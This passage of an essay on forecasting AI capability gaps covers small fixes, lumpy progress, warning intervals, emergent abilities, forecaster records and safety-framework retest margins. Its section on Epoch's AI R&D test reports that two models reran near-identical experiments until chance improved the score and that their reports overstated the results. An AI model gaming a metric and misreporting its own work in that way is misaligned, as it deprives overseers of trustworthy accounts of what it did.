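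The figures also leave out human work. In this literature, a "small" change usually means one that needs little compute, but it can still take a lot of labor. The improved checker needed only about 0.001 percent of the original training compute, but people had to label 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds per label.

Failed attempts are even harder to see. AlphaCode, a programming system, is one of the few cases where some are visible. Its developers added six changes in turn to a model with a billion parameters. Together the changes raised the share of problems solved from 6.7 to 12.2 percent, but three of them slightly lowered the score when added, and all six had been promising enough to publish. The record is much worse for defences against adversarial images, where nearly all the published ideas failed under stronger tests. A change that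 looks obvious afterwards may therefore be the only one that worked among many that had looked just as good.

The record also makes it hard to see how much scale contributed. Davidson and colleagues measured each improvement at the model size its inventors had used, and they say it is unclear how the gains change as models grow. Writing out intermediate steps in a scratchpad was a known remedy for multiplication in 2021 but still failed on large numbers in 2023, so the scratchpad alone does not explain the whole result. In most of the table's cases, a small change was one necessary part of the remedy, and models from a few years earlier might not have been able to use it.

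### Many small pieces or a few large ones

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements and that AI is probably no exception. He wanted to know whether one AI project could suddenly leap far ahead of all the others. That would require progress to be "lumpy", with much of the gain arriving in a few large pieces. *How Lumpy AI Services?* repeats his view that innovation is rarely that lumpy. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* likewise concludes from past cases that large jumps in technology appear to be rare.

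Hanson proposed a test that could prove him wrong, but did not carry it out. In most academic fields, a few papers collect a large share of the citations. Earlier research had found that this pattern is nearly the same across fields once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson reasoned that if progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated too, and he expected that they would not be.

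Hanson also noted that the test could fail if researchers cite each year's papers according to their rank in importance, however large the real differences are. Citations would then follow the same curve in a field with one giant advance as in a field with fifty modest ones. He thought this unlikely and suggested looking at the value of patents as well.

A reader raised the deeper objection that small steps in research can still add up to a sudden jump in results, as they did with the atomic bomb. Many small advances led up to the bomb, but none of them produced any explosion until they were combined, and then they released the energy of about 22,000 tons of TNT. Reasoning models are a milder case, since the written steps, the training algorithm and the automatic checking were all familiar before o1 combined them.

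Progress on a single task often comes in jumps, but these partly average out across many tasks. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 21 separate innovations together made training 15 times faster, an average speedup of about 14 percent each. Someone following a single benchmark over the same period might have seen a sudden jump.

Hanson's critics pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human examples and beat every earlier program. Hanson replied that one large earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes occur, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. By that standard, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning training in 2024 are some evidence that AI progress consists of many small improvements and an occasional large one. But Hanson had originally doubted that an advance would give one team a lasting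 lead, and neither of these did. DeepSeek published a rival to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within about four months.

### If every failure can be trained away

Listing closed gaps can't answer an objection that Kaj Sotala raised in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025). Sotala collected tasks that leading models got wrong, although many were simple enough for a schoolchild. He agreed that developers could easily train models to do any of them, and might do so after reading the essay, so he wrote that later success on these tasks would be no evidence of general intelligence. The models' other training had not been enough for them to do the tasks, and he took this as a sign that they lacked a general ability to notice when a problem is new and adapt to it.

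One task was a puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three grid. The model had to bring the pieces into a given arrangement in the fewest moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it had checked its answer several times, but pieces vanished and reappeared in its solution. GPT-4.5 found a 30-move solution and wrote that it was the shortest.

The shortest solution takes 15 moves. The pieces are 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3 squares from their targets, a total of 15, and each move takes one piece one square, so no solution can be shorter. Claude had the knowledge to solve the puzzle but hadn't applied it. When Sotala first asked how to solve such puzzles in general, Claude named a suitable method, and when given the puzzle again, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15 moves.

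Other examples did not involve puzzles. OpenAI's o1 repeatedly lost at tic-tac-toe in the same way. In a story Claude wrote, a character left her jacket in a closet and later touched an object that was in the jacket's pocket. Sotala thought models were applying stock patterns without taking the actual situation into account.

Readers replied that people also transfer knowledge badly. Students who have learned to solve a puzzle often fail to recognize it when the names and appearance change. Others pointed out that many earlier claims about fundamental limits had been disproved within months. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* observes that larger models had eased many of the problems critics once stressed. Sotala answered that he was predicting a continuing series of new puzzling failures, not permanent failure at any particular task, and that this prediction had also held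 up with each new model.

Later models have had mixed results on the examples themselves. By April 2025, readers reported that o1, o3 and o4-mini had solved the sliding puzzle, at least the first two by writing a search program. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models without tools on a similar puzzle with eight tiles. None solved a single puzzle in the version where a program listed the legal moves at every turn. At tic-tac-toe, the reasoning version of GPT-5 beat a reader in August 2025, while the ordinary version still lost in the usual way. Claude Opus 4.6 also lost a game in March 2026, although it worked out how to play on an online whiteboard by sending commands to the software.

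These results can't settle the argument under Sotala's rule, so tasks that were new to the models are better evidence. The closest thing to such a test is the ARC-AGI-3 games, on which leading models' scores rose from under 1 percent in the spring of 2026 to as much as 81.2 percent in November. Developers knew the format by then and could have trained on similar games, but each game still required the model to work out unfamiliar rules. This is considerable evidence against the strong form of Sotala's claim.

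He also expected models to produce few new results in mathematics and programming, even as they kept improving, but they have since solved open problems. His forecast was more accurate for work that is hard to check, where models still hallucinate and struggle to learn on the job.

Sotala had been about 70 percent confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture, but within weeks he had cut this to 30 percent at most, after a discussion with a reader. When he tried to imagine how such models might succeed, he realized that training could teach general habits, such as checking whether a draft contradicts what came before. Such a habit would catch the jacket mistake and many others without separate training on each.

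Sotala also said that a single breakthrough might be enough to fix failures of this kind, though he expected general intelligence to need more. If reasoning training was that breakthrough, he was right that models needed one but wrong about how far away it was. However, o1 had already had this training when it kept losing at tic-tac-toe, so the improvement since then must have come from more or better reasoning training, or from other changes to the models.

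## How much warning an observer should expect

If reasoning training was the breakthrough that Sotala thought models needed, it was already public when he wrote. A fix can therefore be public while a well-informed observer still expects the gap to last. The amount of warning depends on how long it takes from the first public sign of a fix to its arrival in the strongest models, and on whether anyone recognises the sign. The table gives both for six of the closed gaps.

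| Gap | First public sign | In leading models | Interval | Did people recognise the sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 1970 | 1986 | 16 years | no, it appeared in another field |
| Long sentences in translation | September 2014 | by 2017 | under 3 years | yes |
| Long multiplication | 2021 | by October 2026 | up to 5 years | partly, but tests in 2023 made it look inadequate |
| Multi-step reasoning | 2021 | September 2024 | about 3 years | the parts yes, the combination hardly |
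| Recombining words (SCAN) | 2022 | 2022 | none | yes |
| Accepting very long texts | June 2023 | already there | none | yes, but too late |

The three longest intervals gave the least usable warning because people missed the sign or underrated it. When researchers saw immediately that a fix worked, it reached the leading models in under three years or was part of them from the start.

Six cases support only rough estimates. Once someone has publicly shown that a small change works on a model close to the strongest, an observer should most likely expect a few months' warning. Meta's Code Llama used a variant of rescaled positions about two months after the method appeared, and even o1's new training stage had a published rival within about four months. A new architecture probably takes a year or more, since developers have to train it from scratch and learn how to scale it. The ingredients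 of a fix may be public for two or three years before anyone combines them, but few people can tell in advance which ones will matter.

Suppose a fix is public for 24 months before it reaches the leading models, and an observer has a one-in-four chance of recognising it at the start. The average warning would be six months, but three in four observers would get none. Treating every promising paper as a warning doesn't help much, because many proposed fixes don't work as well as claimed. Researchers re-examined 22 published defences against adversarial images and got past 20 of them, at least in part.

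The missed link between control theory and neural networks wasn't unique. In 1962 Robert Gallager published a method for correcting errors in transmitted messages. In 1982 Judea Pearl arrived at much the same method, now called belief propagation, as a way of reasoning about probabilities. Researchers didn't notice the connection until the 1990s.

### What a tweak is worth in months

A compute-equivalent gain can be turned into time. If the computation used to train leading models grows 4.1-fold a year, roughly its recent pace, then a gain of g is worth

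12 × ln g / ln 4.1 months

of growth. A 5-fold gain, which most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed exceed, equals about 14 months. A 20-fold gain equals about 25 months.

If an observer expects growth in compute alone to close a gap in two years, a tweak equivalent to 5 times more compute cuts the wait to ten months, and one equivalent to 20 times more closes the gap almost immediately. This calculation applies only to the task on which the gain was measured.

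Slower growth in compute would make tweaks matter more. If training compute only doubled each year, a tweak equivalent to a 5-fold increase in compute would match 28 months of growth. A slowdown in spending on chips would therefore delay progress on the gaps that close with scale, but a better prompt could still close a gap with just as little warning.

### When might a new paradigm arrive?

Some gaps may need more than a small change. People who think language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, often conclude that AGI is far off because it requires a new paradigm. In a 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is needed and asks how long it should take to arrive.

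He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He gives only the results, but they follow from a short formula. Let t₀ be the number of years since the last shift of a given size, and suppose that today is a random moment between that shift and the next. The share of the interval that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next shift comes within t years if that share is at least t₀/(t₀ + t), so

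P(within t years) = t / (t₀ + t)

For the transformer, t₀ is nine years, so the chance of an equally large shift within three years is 3/12, or 25 percent. For deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent in about five years. He points out that people who believe in language models expect AGI in about the same time.

The answer depends heavily on which past shift the next one has to match. The table applies the formula to three landmarks from Alexander's list.

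| Shift as large as | Years since | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 3 years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought and extra computation at answer time (2024) | 2 | 33% | 60% | 2 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 10% | 25% | 9 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 6% | 16% | 16 years |

Lindy's law is a way of guessing when we know almost nothing else, and here we know a little more. Alexander's list has one shift as large as the transformer since 2010. If such shifts arrive randomly at a steady average rate of one every 16 years, the chance of another within three years is 17 percent. Counting from 1967, the list has two in 59 years, which gives 10 percent. Alexander would object that the field has far more researchers now and that AI will soon add to them, so he expects the next shift sooner than Lindy's law predicts. Both points are reasonable, and a range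 of 10 to 25 percent seems fair for a shift of that size.

The dates in the list also depend on hindsight. Small experiments would have understated the transformer's advantage, so another shift could have happened since 2017 without anyone knowing it yet. A new paradigm also might not close a particular gap, so the chance that one appears and closes that gap is lower than the chance that one appears at all.

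Alexander argues that as long as language models keep improving with scale, laboratories have little reason to risk a large training run on something else. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try proposals that already exist. A stall would therefore be a warning sign, and the candidates would already be in print, as Titans and Hope are for continual learning.

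### Would a new paradigm come with notice?

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* discusses an older scenario that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did most to popularise. In it, a small team builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power.

Byrnes takes sudden arrival seriously because he doesn't expect language models to become truly dangerous. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Shapira says Byrnes expects them to plateau first, and expects the threat to come from a "brain-like AGI" instead. This would use actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system chooses actions and another predicts how well they will turn out.

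If Byrnes is right, the lead times in the first table are of little use, because they come from the kind of system that would stop improving. A brain-like design might look like a minor research project until its last component worked, and any team that found it would have far more computing power than the inventors of the transformer had. But his argument requires a learning method that is powerful, still unknown, able to run on little computing power, and shows little promise while incomplete. The human brain shows that a powerful method with fairly low computing needs exists. It doesn't show that a half-finished version would look useless, and half-finished versions of the transformer were useful enough to publish.

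Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, also doubted that any known method would lead to AGI, and expected language models to remain useful tools into the 2030s. He expected someone to find a different approach at some unknown point, "probably in 2030s", which might be "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture" or something entirely new. He guessed that the remaining insights were few and would take 5 to 15 years. By default, he expected a catastrophe that kills everyone less than a year after the new approach appears. So someone who is pessimistic about language models can expect AGI later than enthusiasts do, but still with very little warning.

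Both writers expect a break from past trends, and such breaks are rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) searched 37 trends and found ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress at once. The most familiar is the invention of nuclear weapons. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half to twice the power of TNT for the same weight, and the first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times its power.

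The search looked for jumps where people already suspected them, so it can't show how common they are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* instead uses 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. It counts 12 with a big jump (24 percent), and its rough guess is that about four (8 percent) would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. For AI, it raises the chance of being a technology with a big jump to about 30 percent, based on the author's intuition. If AI is such a technology, it puts the chance of a jump at perhaps 2 percent a year, which makes the overall chance 0.6 percent a year.

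This is far below Alexander's 25 percent in three years, but the two estimates are about different events. The transformer was a new paradigm, yet it didn't suddenly add a century of progress to any measure. New paradigms are fairly common in AI, and most of them probably arrive as the transformer did, with early versions that are only somewhat better than what they replace.

AI Impacts reviewed the main arguments that AGI would be an exception and found none convincing, though it considers the question open. Most of its counterarguments are similar. For example, people can copy software cheaply once it exists, but that is true of every program, and a new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse.

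A smooth trend doesn't guarantee warning, however. One reader of *A prior for technological discontinuities* objected that even if a few specialists watch a number climb for some years, the result is just as sudden for everyone else. Conversely, a sudden jump can be predictable. The first intercontinental missiles cut the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace notes that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump, because a missile has to fly extremely fast to travel that far.

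### The last missing piece

Aeroplanes crossed the Atlantic in much the same way. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, no faster than a good ocean liner a few years later. Planes then improved steadily in speed and range, but they couldn't compete with ships on this route until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of gradual progress in speed appeared in the transatlantic record all at once.

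Many AI tasks need several abilities at once. If a task needs five independent abilities, the chance of success is the product of the five separate chances. In the invented example below, a fix raises the fifth ability's chance of success from 5 to 90 percent. The fix appears to help more when the other four abilities are already good.

| Each of the other four abilities | Task success before the fix | Task success after the fix |
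|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| 70% | 1.2% | 21.6% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 59.0% |
| 95% | 4.1% | 73.3% |

The fix adds 69 points on the strongest model but only about 5 on the weakest, so someone who tried it on the weakest model might have dropped it. The fifth ability doesn't have to jump for the whole-task score to rise quickly. If it rises by 17 points a quarter for five quarters while the others stay at 95 percent, success on the whole task rises by about 14 points a quarter, after years of scores close to zero.

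A test of the whole task gives almost no warning here, because its score stays below 5 percent while four of the five abilities go from mediocre to excellent. Testing each ability separately would show that only one obstacle was left. For example, if the inability to learn after deployment is the last obstacle to AI doing ordinary office work, a modest fix could have a very large effect.

The fifth gap may not be the last, though. Suppose the task also needs a sixth, unlisted ability, which is also at 5 percent. Closing the fifth gap then raises success only from 0.2 to 3.7 percent. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate between the AI researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, partly concerns this possibility. A listener at an earlier round had compared it to whack-a-mole, in which hitting one mole brings up the next. Even someone who can name a fix for every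 known shortcoming should expect others that nobody has identified yet.

Demski replied that developers can try as often as they like, so they don't need a complete list in advance. He added that laboratories had already changed course twice when a method reached its limits, with chat training in 2022 and reasoning training in 2024. Benson-Tilsen asked what justified extending that pattern to truly new ideas, which he thinks a strong mind needs in large numbers. Unlimited retries make it likely that developers will eventually overcome each obstacle, but they don't show how many obstacles there are, so an observer can't be confident that the current one is the last.

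AI Impacts considered a related argument about uneven skills and gave a good reason to expect smaller jumps in practice. A machine rarely has to replace a person all at once. If people supply the ability the machine lacks, its strengths become useful early and the change is gradual. This works well when a person can easily take over the weak part, as in checking a draft, but less well when a task runs too fast or too long for anyone to supervise.

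### Emergent abilities and early signals

The same arithmetic underlies a dispute about emergent abilities, which are absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most reported cases came from scoring methods, such as counting an answer as correct only if every part is right. When they used scores that give partial credit, many of the leaps became smooth curves. Wei and colleagues had earlier considered scoring at best a partial explanation.

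Whether GPT-3 was a jump also depends on the measure. Readers of *A prior for technological discontinuities* noted that GPT-3's error in predicting text was close to the existing trend. It had ten times as many parameters as the largest model of a few months before, and it might still have been a jump in common sense or the ability to write code.

Whether these jumps should be called "emergent" hardly matters for warning. A user who needs the whole answer to be correct will experience a jump either way. But if the underlying probabilities rise smoothly, an observer who records them can predict the jump. The observer needs to score answers with partial credit or have access to the probabilities that a model gives to the right answer, and companies often don't offer that access.

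Fine-tuning can give an earlier signal. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on examples of a task they failed when only prompted. The more examples they used, the smaller the model at which scores began to rise. They extrapolated this trend towards zero examples to estimate how large a model would have to be to do the task from a prompt alone. The method worked for models with up to four times as much training computation as the largest one in the analysis. If training computation grows 4.1-fold a year, that gives about a year's notice.

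This method is one of the few that can give warning in advance, rather than measure afterwards how much warning there was. It needs a set of training examples and a family of models of different sizes, so it suits tasks like arithmetic better than tasks like running a business. It also forecasts only the effect of scale, so a new tweak could close the gap sooner than predicted.

### How forecasters did

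The recent record suggests that most people expect AI progress to take longer than it does. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

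The table shows three of the misses. LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they take a person.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
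| Time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most, and he gives two reasons for his errors. First, in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20, but many people see 4 percent and conclude that the gap is still large.

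The largest forecasting miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He adds that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Ruthenis had written that solved mathematics "might invalidate the rest of my predictions", so the bear case about language models is much weaker than it was in 2025.

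Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which superhuman AI arrived within about three years. Measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as they had predicted, and data up to July 2026 raised that figure to about 75 percent. At that rate, what they expected to take 12 months took 16. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

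The forecasts that underestimated the speed of progress were mostly about tasks whose answers a program can check. For gaps in these tasks, forecasters should probably move up any date based on the trend before 2024. The same record gives them much less reason to do so for gaps in judgement or in learning on the job.

### Does AI-run research shorten the interval?

If AI does the research, the search for fixes could speed up. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. The model being tested proposes an experiment and interprets the result, while a second, fixed model writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end chip to make as much progress as possible on one of eight AI research problems. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt at each problem set the standard.

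The main measure is the computation a model needs to match that standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for a person. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

Other results from the same experiment are less dramatic. The quality of the final solution, ignoring how much computation it took, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Real research seldom comes with a clear scoring rule. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the rule on four of the problems, models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress, and efficiency fell by about half. Four problems are too few to make that drop statistically significant.

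They also classified 540 of the solutions by originality. None contained a component that was absent from the literature, and most of the better ones combined known parts. The human solutions contained no inventions either, so the test may not have required any.

In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training method. Their results were compared with a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. That method was published too late for either model to have seen it. Sol, apparently reusing older ideas, achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain once the comparison allowed for Sol's slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and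 their reports overstated the results. Newer models that already knew the human method still failed to match it.

The results of the two tests are consistent if models are good at searching among known ideas but poor at producing new ones. That limit is only partly reassuring, because several of the fixes that closed gaps were new combinations of known parts, with reasoning training the clearest case. A model that can read the whole literature might also find the kind of link that people missed with backpropagation and belief propagation.

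Faster experiments shorten only part of the interval. Suppose a fix takes six months of experiments, then six months of training, safety testing and release. If computing power limited the pace of the experiments, making them 2.3 times as efficient cuts that part to 2.6 months and the total from 12 months to 8.6. Public warning could shrink by more, because if a company's own models find the fix internally, the first public sign may be the finished product.

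### What to watch and how often to test

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written around the start of 2025, says that the most important question is probably how much AI is speeding up AI research, and that people outside the leading laboratories probably won't be able to see the answer. It lists other signs that outsiders can see, including success on tasks without clear right answers and real-world use of AI for increasingly long jobs. It also suggests counting breakthroughs on the scale of o1, and says that AGI within three or four years would probably require at least one a year.

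For a single gap, an observer learns more from tests of the separate abilities behind a task than from the score on the whole task, and more from partial credit than from pass or fail. A fix deserves attention when a second group gets it to work on a different task, because many fixes in the record helped with only one. It deserves more attention when its effect grows with model size. An explanation of why models fail can be as valuable as a fix, as it was for parity, where a proof pointed to the remedy.

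Testing once a year is not often enough. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the best standard score rose from under 1 percent to 62.7 percent between spring and September 2026. An annual test would have missed the change. Testing every three months would have given one reading in between, which is about the least that counts as warning. Tests are worth repeating sooner when a new model appears or when someone publishes a better way of using an existing one. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on those games showed that testers also need to try the best known settings, not just the defaults.

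AI companies face the same problem when they decide whether a model is safe to release. They test the model as it is that day, but users may later find better ways of using it. Companies' safety frameworks have left a margin for this. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 framework called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised their rules, and Jaffe and Sherburn note that the leading companies' frameworks now treat automated AI research as a capability to track.

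If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a fourfold margin lasts about 12 months and a sixfold margin about 15. That is ample if progress comes only from larger training runs. But a single tweak equivalent to a 5-fold increase in compute uses up a fourfold margin as soon as someone publishes it, and one equivalent to a 20-fold increase uses up either margin. The rule about elapsed months therefore protects better against small changes than the rule about compute, provided the company tests again after release and not only before the next model.

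A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it if a later test goes badly, but not once it has published the weights. So the margin for an open model has to cover every improvement that anyone will find for as long as people keep copies.
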